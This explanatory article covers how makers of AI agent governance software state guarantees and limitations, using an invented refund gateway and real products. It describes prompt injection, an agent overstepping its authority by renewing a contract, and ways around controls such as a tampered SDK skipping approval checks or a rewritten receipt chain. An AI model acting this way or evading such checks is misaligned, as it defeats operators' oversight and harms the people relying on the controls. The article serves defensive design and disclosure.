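# Public Trust Documents for AI Governance Software: Guarantees, Known Limitations and Safe Disclosure

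## What public trust documents are and who reads them

AI governance software checks, limits, approves or records what AI systems do. It is separate from the AI model, and one product can be used with models from several companies. Its makers publish descriptions of how it works, lists of what it does and does not protect against, test results, and instructions for reporting a flaw. A public trust document, or trust artifact, is any such document that outsiders can use to judge how far to rely on the product, and why.

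Most of this software exists because of AI agents. An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in steps, each chosen by a large language model. It acts through tool calls. Each call names a tool ("send e-mail", "run database query") and supplies the details. Microsoft (2026) reported in November that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, its platform for tracking them, since the launch in May.

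An agent needs an outside check partly because text can steer it. Shaw's *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) explains that an instruction hidden in a web page or document may lead an agent to call a tool it shouldn't, which is known as prompt injection. An agent can also overreach without an attacker. OpenAI's guide for heads of security, *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), gives the example of an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoices keep moving. The vendor and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but nobody gave it the authority to enter into a contract.

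Governance software puts a check between the agent and its tools. The operator, the organisation that installs, configures and runs the software, writes a set of rules called a policy. The software compares every tool call with the policy, decides whether to allow it, deny it or require a person's approval, and records the decision. According to Shaw, the check can sit in four common places: inside the agent's own code, in a gateway in front of the tools, in a proxy on the agent's network connection, or in a hook that a coding agent runs before each tool call. The location affects what information the check can use. In the product that Shaw studied, a wrapper in the agent's code has access to every detail of the call except its network destination, so a rule about destinations is of little use there. The network proxy has access to the destination but not the tool's definition.

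*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) makes a good argument that the third answer, approval by a person, is not a safety system by itself, although it can look like one. Approval is an action that a governance mechanism invokes, and most of the work is deciding when to ask for it, what to show the reviewer and what a "yes" permits. A fleet of agents also generates more requests than people can review carefully.

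### The example gateway

The worked examples from here on use an invented product called the example gateway. It checks each action an AI agent requests, asks a person to approve the risky ones and keeps a log. Suppose a furniture retailer uses it to check a customer-service agent's actions. The retailer's policy allows refunds of up to 200 dollars without approval, requires a manager's approval for those above 200 and up to 2,000 dollars, and forbids larger ones. A customer writes that a wardrobe arrived broken, and the agent decides to refund 450 dollars.

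1. The agent issues a tool call with the name of the refund tool, the order number and the amount. The call goes to the gateway, because only the gateway holds the password for the payment system.
2. The gateway establishes which agent is asking and in what role, and compares the call with every rule for that role. The agent may use the refund tool, but the amount is above 200 dollars, so the answer is "require approval".
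3. The gateway holds the call and shows a manager the order, the amount and the account that will receive the money.
4. The manager approves. The gateway checks that the call it is about to release is identical to the one the manager saw, and that nobody has used this approval before.
5. The gateway writes the decision, the result of each rule, the version of the policy and the manager's name to its log. Once the entry is safely on disk, it forwards the call to the payment system.

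Real products work in much this way. AegisAgent's *Security Model* (2026) sets out how the small open-source project ties each approval to a cryptographic fingerprint of the exact action, so that an agent cannot get approval for one action and then carry out another. The order of events in step 5 follows the rule in Shaw's *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) that the software gives no answer until the record of that answer is durable. If the order were reversed, a crash at the wrong moment could leave a refund with no trace of who authorised it, and the retailer would have nothing to show an auditor.

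If the log database stops responding just before step 5, the outcome depends on how the retailer has set the gateway. If it is set to fail closed, it refuses the refund and the customer waits. If it is set to fail open, the refund goes ahead with no decision on record. Either setting can be reasonable, depending on what the agent does, but an operator has to know which one is on. Oathpost, the governance product that Shaw built and tested, fails open with an alert by default, even for roles where the operator has switched enforcement on. Oathpost also has an observe mode, useful for trying out a policy, in which it records the calls it would have refused but lets them run. A "deny" in the log therefore doesn't always mean that Oathpost stopped the call.

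### Five terms

A guarantee is a property that the maker says always holds as long as the stated assumptions hold. The gateway's guarantee is that no refund above 200 dollars reaches the payment system without a recorded approval. An assumption is a condition outside the product on which the guarantee depends, in this case that the agent has no other route to the payment system. If an engineer gives the agent its own password to the payment system, the agent can bypass the gateway, and the guarantee no longer applies even though the gateway still works as designed.

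A non-guarantee is a property that the maker says the product does not provide, so that nobody relies on it. For example, "The gateway does not check whether the customer deserves the refund." A known limitation is a shortfall in the present version that the maker has found and could in principle reduce, such as "This version checks each call separately, so five $190 refunds to one customer pass without approval." The two differ largely in what the maker intended the product to do. The maker never meant the gateway to assess whether a refund is deserved, but could make the next version add up refunds to the same customer.

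A failure mode is a specific way the product can stop doing its job, for example, "If the log database is full and the operator has chosen to fail open, refunds go through with no record of a decision." Makers do not know all of their products' failure modes. Shaw sent more than a thousand generated test cases through Oathpost's four checkpoints and found that one checkpoint never consulted the policy for a small class of unusual inputs. The policy and the component that evaluates it were both correct. Nobody could have documented this failure for operators before a test revealed it.

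Published documents mix these categories. AegisAgent lists the integrity of the host operating system as a non-guarantee but adds that the product assumes a trusted host, which makes it an assumption in the sense used here. The mixing does little harm, since readers learn either way that someone else is responsible for protecting the host.

### The documents and the questions behind them

Makers use the names below loosely, and one page often does the work of two. The questions are more stable than the titles.

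| Document | Question a reader brings to it |
|---|---|
| Security model | What does the maker promise, on what assumptions, and what does it leave to others? |
| Threat model | Which attackers and attacks did the maker consider, where could they get in, and what risk remains? |
| Limitations page | What does the product not do, or not do yet? |
| Architecture overview | What are the parts, and which check happens at which step of a request? |
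| Test report | What did somebody try against the product, under what conditions, and how often did it hold? |
| Compliance certificate | Did an outside assessor find that the maker meets a given standard? |
| Vulnerability-reporting policy | Where does a person who finds a flaw send it, and what happens next? |

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit has such a set of documents. The toolkit is free, open-source software that intercepts an agent's actions before they run. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026), published in April, presented it as the first toolkit to address all ten risks on a list of dangers in AI agents by OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues security risks in software. The toolkit's security pages are less promotional than this announcement. Their index, Microsoft's *Security*, links to a threat model, a page on keeping different customers' data apart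 (with a checklist for operators), an explanation of how the toolkit calculates its trust scores for agents, a description of the automatic scans of every proposed code change, a comparison with the OWASP list, dated notes from security audits, and instructions for reporting a vulnerability.

The threat model is the central document in the set. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* analyses four trust boundaries, which are points where data or commands pass between parts that do not fully trust each other: from people to agents, from one agent to another, from agents to tools, and from agents to the systems that build and release software. Microsoft rates the boundary between agents and tools as the most dangerous, because an attacker who gets past the check there can run code or steal data. The document then gives an example and the main defences for each of the six categories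 in STRIDE, a standard checklist of threats (spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege). Microsoft also lists the residual risks, more frankly than in the announcement, and includes the risk that a human approver makes an unsafe decision under time pressure.

The other documents are harder to find. Microsoft describes the index as the canonical home for all of the toolkit's security documentation, yet it has no entry for Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*. That page covers what the toolkit does not do, including that its logs record what agents attempted but not what happened as a result. A reader who starts at the index can reach it only through references in the threat model. The fullest architecture overview is a blog post, *Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026), signed with a Microsoft account name. It includes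 an example in which an agent asks to delete a user's record and the policy requires two approvals within thirty minutes. Microsoft provides its own comparisons of the toolkit with outside standards instead of a certificate, and keeps them in another folder. The April announcement reports more than 9,500 tests across all packages, which is evidence of effort, but a reader who doesn't know what the tests check cannot connect that figure to any particular guarantee.

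### Earlier documents about AI

The format comes from documents about AI models and services. In August 2018, *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018), a paper from IBM, proposed that suppliers of AI services fill in a declaration covering purpose, performance, safety, security and provenance, for customers to examine. It borrowed the idea from the supplier's declaration of conformity, a standardised and often voluntary document in which manufacturers in other industries describe a product's origins and testing. Two months later, *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) proposed a standard report on a single trained model, including how well it performs for different groups of people. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Meta, presented system cards, which describe the components of a whole system and how they interact.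 OpenAI and Anthropic now publish documents called system cards for their leading models, with results from safety tests.

A document about a model does not cover the software around it. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues at the software company Red Hat, 2025) compares the model to an engine, which goes nowhere without a chassis, wheels and steering. Describing every part separately is not enough either, because a component's behaviour can change inside a larger system, as *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) points out. In the retailer's case, a model card could accurately report how often the agent's language model obeys instructions hidden in a customer's e-mail. It could not cover whether the gateway fails open, whether an approval given on Monday can be reused on Tuesday, or whether the agent has a second route to the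 payment system. Somebody at the retailer can change all of these in an afternoon without making the model card any less accurate.

### Who reads them, and to decide what

Winecoff and Bogen reviewed 37 proposed formats for AI documentation and 22 empirical studies, and concluded that no single form serves all readers equally well. A dense technical report may suit researchers but not other readers, and a document that satisfies a compliance department may be of little practical help to the people deploying the system. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue that a company should identify its readers and the decisions they have to make before it chooses what to publish. They borrow a test from financial reporting, under which information is material if omitting, misstating or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions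 of the report's main users. Both have a stake in the matter, since Wallace works at Partnership on AI, which has drafted disclosure recommendations for companies, and Allison-Hope counts it among his clients. They mostly have corporate reporting in mind, but the test also applies to governance software, where what counts as material differs for each reader.

The buyer decides whether to buy the product and which agents to put behind it. For the furniture retailer, the guarantee about refunds matters to that decision. So does the assumption that the agent has no other route to the money, because closing the other routes may cost more than the gateway. OpenAI suggests that companies ask outside vendors for threat models and past security audits before connecting their services to an agent.

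The operator already has the product and decides how to configure it and what to add. Defaults matter most to this reader. Microsoft warns in its threat model that the toolkit allows every action if nobody has loaded any policy files, so a company can believe its agents are under control when they are not. AegisAgent states that the software enforces whatever policy the operator loads, including a mistaken one.

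Security researchers read these documents to learn where to look and whether a finding is new. A weakness already listed as a known limitation may not need reporting, but a finding that breaks a guarantee does, and the reporting policy sets out the process. In *Reporting a Security Vulnerability*, Microsoft asks for private reports and gives typical waits of 24 hours for an acknowledgement and five business days for a first assessment. Researchers also help improve the documents. Microsoft credits Periculo, an outside firm that tested the toolkit by attacking it, with identifying the missing-policy problem and three related ones.

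Regulators decide whether a company has met its legal duties and whether to investigate. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events, as Shaw notes. A regulator looking at the retailer would therefore care more about what the log contains and whether entries can go missing than about how fast the gateway answers.

The affected public includes the customer with the broken wardrobe, who did not choose the gateway and may not know that it exists. If the refund never arrives, the customer has to decide whether to complain, and to whom. Unlike a threat model, a plain statement that a manager reviews large refunds and that the retailer keeps a record of each decision would help the customer decide. In practice, consumer groups and other civil society organisations are more likely than customers to read trust documents. Allison-Hope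 and Wallace say these organisations need information about a company's effects on people, which they use to press for protection.

Attackers read the same pages to decide whether the product is worth attacking and where to start. The maker doesn't write for them but can't keep them out. Operators can add Microsoft's warning about missing policy files to their installation checklist, but attackers can also use it to decide what to try first.

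## How guarantees and non-guarantees are stated

Suppose the maker of the example gateway advertises that it "prevents unauthorised actions". Nobody could test this claim, because it doesn't specify who authorises actions or which actions the gateway can detect. A buyer can check a guarantee only if the maker supplies six things: the property that always holds, the events it covers, the assumptions behind it, the mechanism that enforces it, the evidence that the mechanism works, and what the maker will do if the guarantee is broken.

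### From a slogan to a guarantee

The maker can rewrite the slogan one part at a time.

1. Replace "unauthorised" with a property. The word could mean against the retailer's policy, against the law, or against what a sensible manager would have wanted. The gateway can consult only the policy, so the property becomes "no refund above 200 dollars reaches the payment system without a manager's approval".
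2. Name the events. The gateway sees only the calls that agents send through it, blocks them only when enforcement is on, and looks at each call separately. The guarantee therefore covers each single refund that an agent requests through the gateway while enforcement is on. It leaves out the customer who gets five refunds of 190 dollars.
3. List the assumptions. The agent has no other route to the payment system, the retailer has loaded the refund policy, nobody has tampered with the computer that runs the gateway, and only managers can log in to managers' accounts.
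4. Describe the mechanism. The gateway holds the call and releases it only if it is identical to the call the manager approved and nobody has used that approval before. With this description a buyer can tell the gateway apart from a product that merely instructs the agent, in its prompt, to ask first.
5. Give evidence that matches the property. "We run 9,000 tests" doesn't. "In version 2.3 we changed the amount or the account after approval in 500 test calls, and the gateway refused all 500" does. (A claim about a rate, such as the share of attacks a filter catches, needs statistical evidence.)
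6. Commit to a response. If somebody gets a large refund through without approval while the assumptions hold, the maker will treat it as a vulnerability, release a fix and tell operators which versions it affects.

The finished guarantee might read: "While enforcement is on, the gateway releases no single refund above 200 dollars unless a manager has approved that exact refund. This holds if the gateway is the agent's only route to the payment system, the refund policy is loaded, and the host computer and managers' accounts are secure." The evidence and the response would follow below it. This is much less impressive than the slogan, but a researcher could disprove it by finding one refund that violates it, and an operator can check the assumptions before switching the agent on.

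### AegisAgent's six guarantees

AegisAgent is a small project, but its security model, dated 16 June 2026, follows much of this form. The software has two main parts. The SDK (software development kit), a library built into the agent's program, intercepts every tool call before it runs. A separate gateway compares the call with the policy, arranges approvals and stores the records. The maintainers list six guarantees, G1 to G6, and state that the software enforces them by construction, whatever the configuration.

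G1 guarantees that the software fails closed, and the maintainers list the cases. The gateway denies calls from unregistered agents or to unregistered tools, calls with an expired or already used approval, and high-risk calls when it cannot write to the log. The SDK refuses any action that changes something or carries high risk if it cannot reach the gateway. This list is more informative than its introductory sentence, according to which every unrecoverable uncertainty leads to a denial. Two of the entries cover only some actions, and none covers a low-risk read while the gateway is down.

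Some makers choose not to fail closed. The software company Mirantis has a security model for Lens Agents, its platform for running agents on company systems. A table in it, headed "What we are honest about", states that a database outage can delay log entries and that writing to the log never blocks an agent, because Mirantis puts availability first. A bank that must account for every action would probably want AegisAgent's rule, while a company whose agents keep a website running at night might prefer Mirantis's. Both makers tell operators what to expect during an outage.

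G2 covers the fingerprint that ties each approval to one exact action. The fingerprint comes from a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length. The same text always produces the same string, and with a strong function such as SHA-256, which AegisAgent uses, nobody has a practical way to find a second text that produces it. When a manager approves the 450-dollar refund, the gateway stores the hash of that action. Just before the refund runs, the SDK computes the hash again. If the agent has changed 450 to 4,500 or swapped the account number, the two hashes differ and the SDK blocks the refund. Each approval also expires and works only once, so the agent cannot reuse an old one.

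A program can write the same action in several ways, for example with the amount before or after the order number, and each version has a different hash. AegisAgent therefore converts every action to a standard form before hashing it, with the fields sorted and the spacing fixed. The gateway and the SDKs for different programming languages must produce exactly the same bytes, or valid approvals would fail. The maintainers check this automatically with a shared set of test cases, which provides the kind of evidence needed for step 5.

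G3 is a defence against prompt injection. Each call has one of six labels showing how much the software trusts the content that triggered it. A fixed rule forbids any action that changes something if the label is "untrusted external" or "malicious suspected", and no risk score can override the rule. The guarantee is precise enough for readers to see what it doesn't cover. Another label is for semi-trusted customers. If the furniture retailer's customers had this label, the rule would not stop an agent from acting on an instruction hidden in a customer's e-mail, and the retailer would have to rely on approvals and its other policies. The rule also omits the label "unknown", although under G1 the software should deny whatever is uncertain.

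G4 is that the gateway issues a receipt for every authorised action that runs, and that anyone checking the receipts can detect an alteration, a gap or a forgery. The receipts form a hash chain. In simplified form, if *r*ₙ is the content of receipt *n* and H is the hash function, the hash of that receipt is

*h*ₙ = H(*r*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁).

Each hash depends on all the receipts before it. If somebody changes the amount in receipt 2, that receipt's hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in receipt 3. This guarantees that the change can be detected but does not prevent it.

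The last two guarantees cover parts of the system outside the decision to allow or block an action. Under G5, incident monitoring runs separately from the path that actions take, so a monitoring failure cannot let an action through. The only language model in AegisAgent writes accounts of past incidents and cannot allow or block anything. Under G6, every database query includes the customer's identifier, which keeps different organisations' data apart.

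### Checking the guarantees against the exclusions

A list of nine non-guarantees follows the guarantees. Readers need to read the two lists together because some non-guarantees remove a large part of a guarantee.

The most serious non-guarantee is that AegisAgent does not protect against a malicious copy of the SDK that skips the hash check. The maintainers acknowledge that failing closed does not work in that case, and G2 depends on the same check. How much this matters depends on the agent. The retailer's customer-service agent can only request refunds and send messages, so an attacker who controls it through a hidden instruction has no obvious way to alter the SDK. A coding agent might be able to alter it, because its job is to edit files and run programs, possibly on the machine where the SDK is installed. The maintainers recommend signed releases and a list of software components, which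 help an operator confirm that the SDK was genuine on arrival but don't stop an agent from editing it afterwards. Keeping the passwords for tools out of the agent's reach would help more, because an agent that skipped the check would still lack access to the tools. AegisAgent includes this arrangement in a table of attack tactics but not in any of the six guarantees.

The guarantees exclude the correctness of policies, which is the operator's responsibility, but the rule that blocks untrusted content under G3 is written as a policy. If operators can delete or weaken that rule, G3 depends on configuration, and the security model doesn't make clear whether they can. G1 has a similar problem. For agents that work offline, the maintainers tell operators to set the SDK to fail closed beforehand and to run a local gateway, which is hard to reconcile with a guarantee that holds by construction.

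The qualification to G4 is in the deployment notes, five sections after the guarantee. Signing the receipts is optional, and without signatures the maintainers call the chain "tamper-evident, not tamper-proof" against someone who has taken over the whole database. Even this overstates the protection, because the hash function is public. Someone who can rewrite the database can change receipt 2, recompute its hash, and do the same for every later receipt. The new chain passes the check, and the change can be detected only by comparing the chain with a copy of an earlier hash kept elsewhere. Signatures make the forgery harder because they require a secret key, although an attacker who also controls the gateway's computer may be able to use the key. AegisAgent's list of attackers includes an insider who tampers with receipts. An operator worried about this should turn signing on and regularly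 send the latest hash to a system the insider cannot reach.

The security model covers the last two parts of a guarantee in less detail. A table links each property to the source files that implement it. An auditor can use it to find the relevant code, but it isn't evidence that the code works. For tests, the maintainers refer readers to a companion threat model. They don't commit to any response if somebody breaks one of the six properties.

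### Sorting the exclusions

AegisAgent's nine non-guarantees require different things of the reader, which a single list hides. It helps to separate the assumptions from three other groups: excluded threats, which are harms the product does not try to prevent; operator duties, which are tasks the maker leaves to whoever runs the software; and residual risks, which are what remains of threats the product does address.

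| Group | AegisAgent's entries | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded threat | An approved action that was a bad idea; prompt injection into the language model itself; attacks that overload the gateway | Find another control, or accept the risk |
| Assumption | A genuine SDK; a secure host operating system | Check that it is true, and keep it true |
| Operator duty | Correct policies; encryption of stored data beyond what the host provides; a local gateway for offline agents | Assign the task to somebody |
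| Residual risk | New forms of attack that the detection rules don't recognise | Watch for incidents and plan a response |

Some entries could go in two groups. For instance, AegisAgent elsewhere describes tampering with a running SDK as a residual risk, and prompt injection is partly a residual risk because G3 limits the damage without preventing the injection. The choice of group matters less than telling the operator what to do. "You must test your own policies" is harder to ignore than "Does not guarantee the correctness of policies", which is easy to skim past as legal caution.

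Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* for the Agent Governance Toolkit (AGT) uses a more compact format, a table with two columns, "AGT Is" and "AGT Is Not". Five of its eight rows appear here, slightly shortened, with an added column of mistakes that each row could prevent.

| AGT is | AGT is not | A mistake this could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Governance of actions at run time | Model safety or content moderation | Expecting it to catch a false statement in an e-mail that the agent may send |
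| Deterministic policy enforcement | Probabilistic guardrails | Expecting it to use judgement where no rule applies |
| Application-layer middleware | Isolation by the operating system or hardware | Relying on it to contain an agent that runs its own code |
| An audit trail of actions | An audit trail of outcomes | Treating "allowed" in the log as proof that the customer got the money |
| Enforcement infrastructure | A turnkey compliance solution | Telling a regulator that installing it meets a legal duty |

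The table format works well because it puts each exclusion beside the feature that a reader could confuse with it, which a list of non-guarantees at the end of a document does not do. But the table has no room for assumptions, including an important one that "deterministic policy enforcement" depends on.

Microsoft states that the toolkit, once properly set up with policies, enforces all rules before an action runs. Its threat model warns about the case where nobody has loaded any policies. Microsoft gives the example of a developer who adds the toolkit to an agent but forgets to load the policy files. The dashboard shows the agent as "governed" while nothing is enforced. The toolkit fails closed when an error occurs during a policy check, but a missing policy isn't an error. Strictly speaking, the guarantee still holds because there are no rules to enforce, but it gives the operator no protection.

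An exclusion empties a guarantee in this way when it covers something that happens in ordinary use. Few operators will face a forged SDK, but forgetting a file during installation is common enough that makers should expect it. Microsoft provides commands that check whether policies are loaded and recommends running the toolkit in strict mode, which denies every action that no rule allows. Making strict mode the default would be better, because a missing policy file would then stop the agent from working and the developer would find out within minutes.

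Exclusions can also leave a guarantee with little value by narrowing the events it covers. The toolkit checks each action separately. In another of Microsoft's examples, the policy allows an agent to read a database and to post to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The agent reads the customer list and posts it in a public channel, and both actions comply with the policy. The guarantee covers only individual actions, so it would not cover this leak, even if the operator bought the toolkit mainly to prevent leaks.

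### Rules from established software

Makers of governance software can borrow these distinctions from existing documents. Microsoft's *Security Servicing Criteria for Windows*, first published in 2018 and last revised in October 2024, probably has the most developed rules for the sixth part of a guarantee, the maker's response. Under these rules, Microsoft intends to fix a flaw in Windows with a security update or guidance if the flaw violates the goal of a security boundary or security feature and is severe enough. Otherwise, by default, it will only consider a fix for the next version.

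A security boundary separates code and data that have different levels of trust. Microsoft lists ten in Windows and states the goal of each in about one sentence. For example, the user boundary is meant to ensure that one user cannot access or tamper with another user's code and data without authorisation. These goals are guarantees in the sense used here, with a commitment attached. Microsoft also lists non-boundaries, which people commonly mistake for boundaries. It adds that no component counts as a boundary unless Microsoft has named it as one, which is useful because no list of exclusions can be complete.

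Defence-in-depth features make an attack harder but have known gaps in their design. By default, Microsoft doesn't issue updates for ways around them, reasoning that an attacker would still need another flaw or a trick to do harm. One such feature is User Account Control, the Windows prompt that asks for an administrator's consent before a system-wide change. Users could easily mistake this prompt for a firm barrier, but Microsoft doesn't commit to fixing it as one. The approval step in a governance product could be misread in the same way, so an operator should ask whether it is a boundary, which the maker will fix if an agent gets around it, or an extra layer that usually helps. For Lens Agents, Mirantis explains that the autonomy levels, which limit how independently an agent works, are only instructions in the agent's prompt and that prompt injection can bypass them. It identifies the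 sandbox, the policy engine and the limits on credentials as the real boundary.

Under Microsoft's criteria, a feature doesn't qualify for servicing if it depends on something that Microsoft won't service by default. Shielded virtual machines, which are meant to protect data from a malicious administrator, don't qualify because they depend on keeping administrators out of the core of the operating system, and Microsoft doesn't treat that separation as a boundary. By the same rule, AegisAgent's approvals could be no stronger than the protection of the SDK that checks them.

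The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) awards badges to open-source projects that meet its criteria at the passing, silver or gold level. Its *FLOSS Best Practices Criteria (All Levels)* requires a project seeking silver to document what security users can and cannot expect from the software. The project must also publish an assurance case, which is a reasoned argument that the software meets those expectations. The case must include a threat model, identify the trust boundaries, and argue that the developers applied secure design principles and countered common weaknesses. These requirements cover the guaranteed property, the exclusions and some of the evidence. They apply only from silver upwards, so a passing badge does not show that a project has documented any of this.

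Listing everything a gateway doesn't do would be useless. The *Self-assessment* template from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts open-source projects for cloud computing, helps narrow the list. Projects state their goals, including security guarantees, and then the non-goals that a reasonable reader of the project's literature could believe to be in scope. In the template's example, an invented storage product called Flibble lets only people with a key change the data, but it does not stop a person with a key from storing so much data that the owner faces a large bill.

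Under CNCF's reasonable-reader test, a maker that claims more in its marketing has to list more exclusions. Microsoft's announcement includes a claim about all ten OWASP risks, so a reader could well believe that the toolkit detects hidden instructions that corrupt an agent's reasoning. Microsoft states on its limitations page that it does not, and under the test that exclusion should be prominent. The example gateway's maker could apply the test by giving the sales page to a few people who don't know the product, asking them what it prevents, and writing a non-goal for each wrong answer.

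### Do disclaimers push responsibility onto users?

Lists of exclusions can serve the maker better than the reader. A company may release a risky product, describe the risk accurately, and then treat whatever follows as the user's decision. This became a public dispute in November 2025, when Microsoft began previewing features that let AI agents work with files and applications on a PC for members of its Windows testing programme.

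Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), the support page for the preview, warned that malicious content in a document or on the screen could override an agent's instructions and cause it to steal data or install malware. Windows Central's *Microsoft has issued an urgent warning to Windows 11 users* quoted the page's advice to "only enable this feature if you understand the security implications". The features were off by default. Only an administrator could turn them on, and doing so enabled them for everyone who used the computer.

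PC Gamer's *Microsoft confirms that its new AI agent in Windows 11 hallucinates* objected that typical users cannot judge how likely such an attack is. It concluded that Microsoft was, for the time being, "shunting the responsibility onto users". Microsoft had also published principles for agents, one of which was that users approve all requests for their data and all actions taken. PC Gamer pointed out that these principles looked like aspirations, since Microsoft would hardly need the warnings if they were guarantees. The objection is even stronger for other people who use the computer, because one administrator could accept the risk for a whole family and the rest might never see the warning.

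Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025), posted the month before, gave a partial answer. It explained that agents would run under their own accounts in a contained workspace, built on "recognized security boundaries that Microsoft will defend" under the company's servicing criteria. The support page adds that the workspace runs in a separate Windows session. The criteria list both the user boundary and the session boundary, so if an agent breaks out of its account or session, Microsoft has committed to treating that as its own problem to fix.

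The commitment does not cover the attack in the warning. When the preview began, turning the features on gave agents read and write access to six personal folders, including Documents and Pictures, if they needed it. An agent that obeyed a hidden instruction to delete the contents of Documents would not cross a boundary, because it had permission to change that folder. By early December, Windows asked for consent before an agent could use those folders and let users set access for each agent. These controls gave users a way to limit the risk, and they are a better response to PC Gamer's objection than the boundaries are.

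Leaving out a warning doesn't make an agent safer, and users then carry the same risk without knowing it. It's also reasonable to leave some tasks to the operator, since a retailer knows which refunds need a manager's approval and the gateway's maker doesn't. A disclaimer is fair if its reader can understand the risk and act on it, such as by writing a policy, closing a second route to the payment system or refusing access to a folder. Telling a home user to "understand the security implications" of prompt injection fails that test, because even specialists struggle to estimate the risk. In such a case the maker should reduce the risk or narrow what the product can do, even if it publishes the warning.

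Microsoft has since moved in that direction. In June 2026 it announced execution containers for agents, in which a developer or administrator specifies which files and network destinations an agent may use. InfoQ (2026) reported that the preview's documentation warned against treating it as a final and complete security boundary. Microsoft made the containers generally available in October. According to its announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, the policy stays outside the agent's control, so an agent cannot grant itself more access. Later that month, Windows Central's *Microsoft warns AI agents "can't be trusted" despite investing billions* quoted the head of Microsoft's security business, Hayete Gallot, as writing that frontier models, "regardless of their origin, cannot be trusted". The 2025 warning left users to decide whether to trust an agent. The containers are meant to limit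 the damage if that trust is misplaced, which demands less of users, but a developer or administrator still has to write a sensible policy.

### When a false guarantee becomes a deceptive claim

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against companies that make deceptive claims about their products. Its 2025 case against Workado concerned a tool that detects AI-written text, but the legal reasoning would also apply to security claims about governance software.

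Workado advertised that its AI Content Detector could tell with 98.3 percent accuracy whether a person or an AI had written a text. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the company hadn't built, trained or tested the tool's model. Students in Norway had made it for an undergraduate thesis, trained it on abstracts of research papers and published it with their test results. The 98.3 percent came from their tests on academic text, but Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other everyday writing. On non-academic text, the students' best overall accuracy was 74.5 percent, and the model recognised only 53.2 percent of the AI-written texts. The FTC's April 2025 announcement of the case gave the second figure, rounded to 53 percent, as the tool's accuracy on general content, although it covers only AI-written texts.

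The 98.3 percent figure was a real result, but in the FTC's view it became deceptive when Workado applied it to a use other than the one it was measured for. The evidence for the guarantee didn't match the events the guarantee covered. The accurate figures were already on the internet, but that did not protect Workado. A maker of governance software should therefore not count on a limitations page to make up for an exaggerated claim on the home page.

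The FTC charged that the claim was false or misleading, "or was not substantiated at the time the representation was made". The last part means that a company can get into trouble for making a claim without adequate evidence, even if nobody proves the claim false. Suppose the example gateway's maker advertises that no large refund gets past the gateway without approval, but has never tried to get one past. On the FTC's reasoning, the claim could be deceptive even if the gateway works perfectly. A maker that tested the gateway properly, stated its assumptions and stopped making the claim when it learned of an unexpected flaw would be in a much better position. It would not be entirely safe, since the charge also covers false claims.

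Workado settled the case without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court has tested the reasoning. The FTC gave final approval by a 3-0 vote in August 2025. Its *Decision and Order* forbids Workado from making any claim about how well its detection products work unless it has competent and reliable evidence whenever it makes or repeats the claim. That means tests or other evidence that qualified people have produced objectively, using methods their profession accepts as reliable. Workado must keep the test data, its reasons for thinking the data suit the expected use, and any evidence that contradicts its claims, including customer complaints. Each violation may cost Workado up to $53,088.

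Two civil society groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to require independent testing as well. The FTC declined. It agreed that evidence for a claim can include independent tests, but considered the ban on unsupported claims and the duty to keep records sufficient. The order binds only Workado, but other makers can use it as a practical guide to what to have on file before they publish a guarantee. They are most likely to overlook the requirement to have evidence each time they repeat a claim, because a sentence that was true of version 1 can stay on a website for years while the product changes.

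## How failure modes and known limitations are found, written and updated

The example gateway's guarantee about large refunds may stay the same for years, but its list of known limitations should change with almost every release. After someone finds a limitation, the maker confirms it, rates it, writes it up and announces it. Later versions reduce it and perhaps remove it.

### Finding and confirming a limitation

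The Agent Governance Toolkit's page of known limitations has twelve numbered entries, and Microsoft credits outsiders with finding three of them. Mojar AI pointed out that the toolkit doesn't control what agents read. An agent may fetch a confidential personnel document with a permitted search tool and summarise it in a permitted Slack message, and the toolkit can't detect that confidential information has moved. Moltbook pointed out that the toolkit doesn't track the credentials an agent holds. If an agent is given e-mail access for one task and keeps it during the next, an attacker who takes over the agent in the second task gets that access too. Periculo identified the missing-policy problem. All three looked at the circumstances around an action instead of the action itself, and a team building a checker for actions could easily overlook those circumstances.

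Makers also find flaws by accident, or because somebody else had a similar one. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, on catastrophic risks from its AI models, has examples of both. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a blog commentary, recounts that Anthropic had misconfigured the filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of its training data. Nobody noticed for several generations of models, until staff investigated a new model's odd behaviour. In another case, Anthropic's models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs, which the company discovered only when incidents at OpenAI prompted it to review its old records. Anthropic discloses its failures partly so that other developers will check for the same gaps, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Makers of governance software could likewise use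 each other's limitations pages as lists of things to test.

Confirming a finding means reproducing it and deciding what kind of flaw it is. Suppose the furniture retailer's finance team tells the gateway's maker that one customer received five refunds of 190 dollars in an afternoon. The maker repeats the five calls on the current version with default settings, and all five go through. This breaks no guarantee, so the finding becomes a known limitation. If the team had found a 450-dollar refund that went through on an approval that had already been used, the maker would have a vulnerability to fix. The maker should also repeat the test on older versions that customers still run, since those customers will want to know whether upgrading helps.

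### Rating a failure mode

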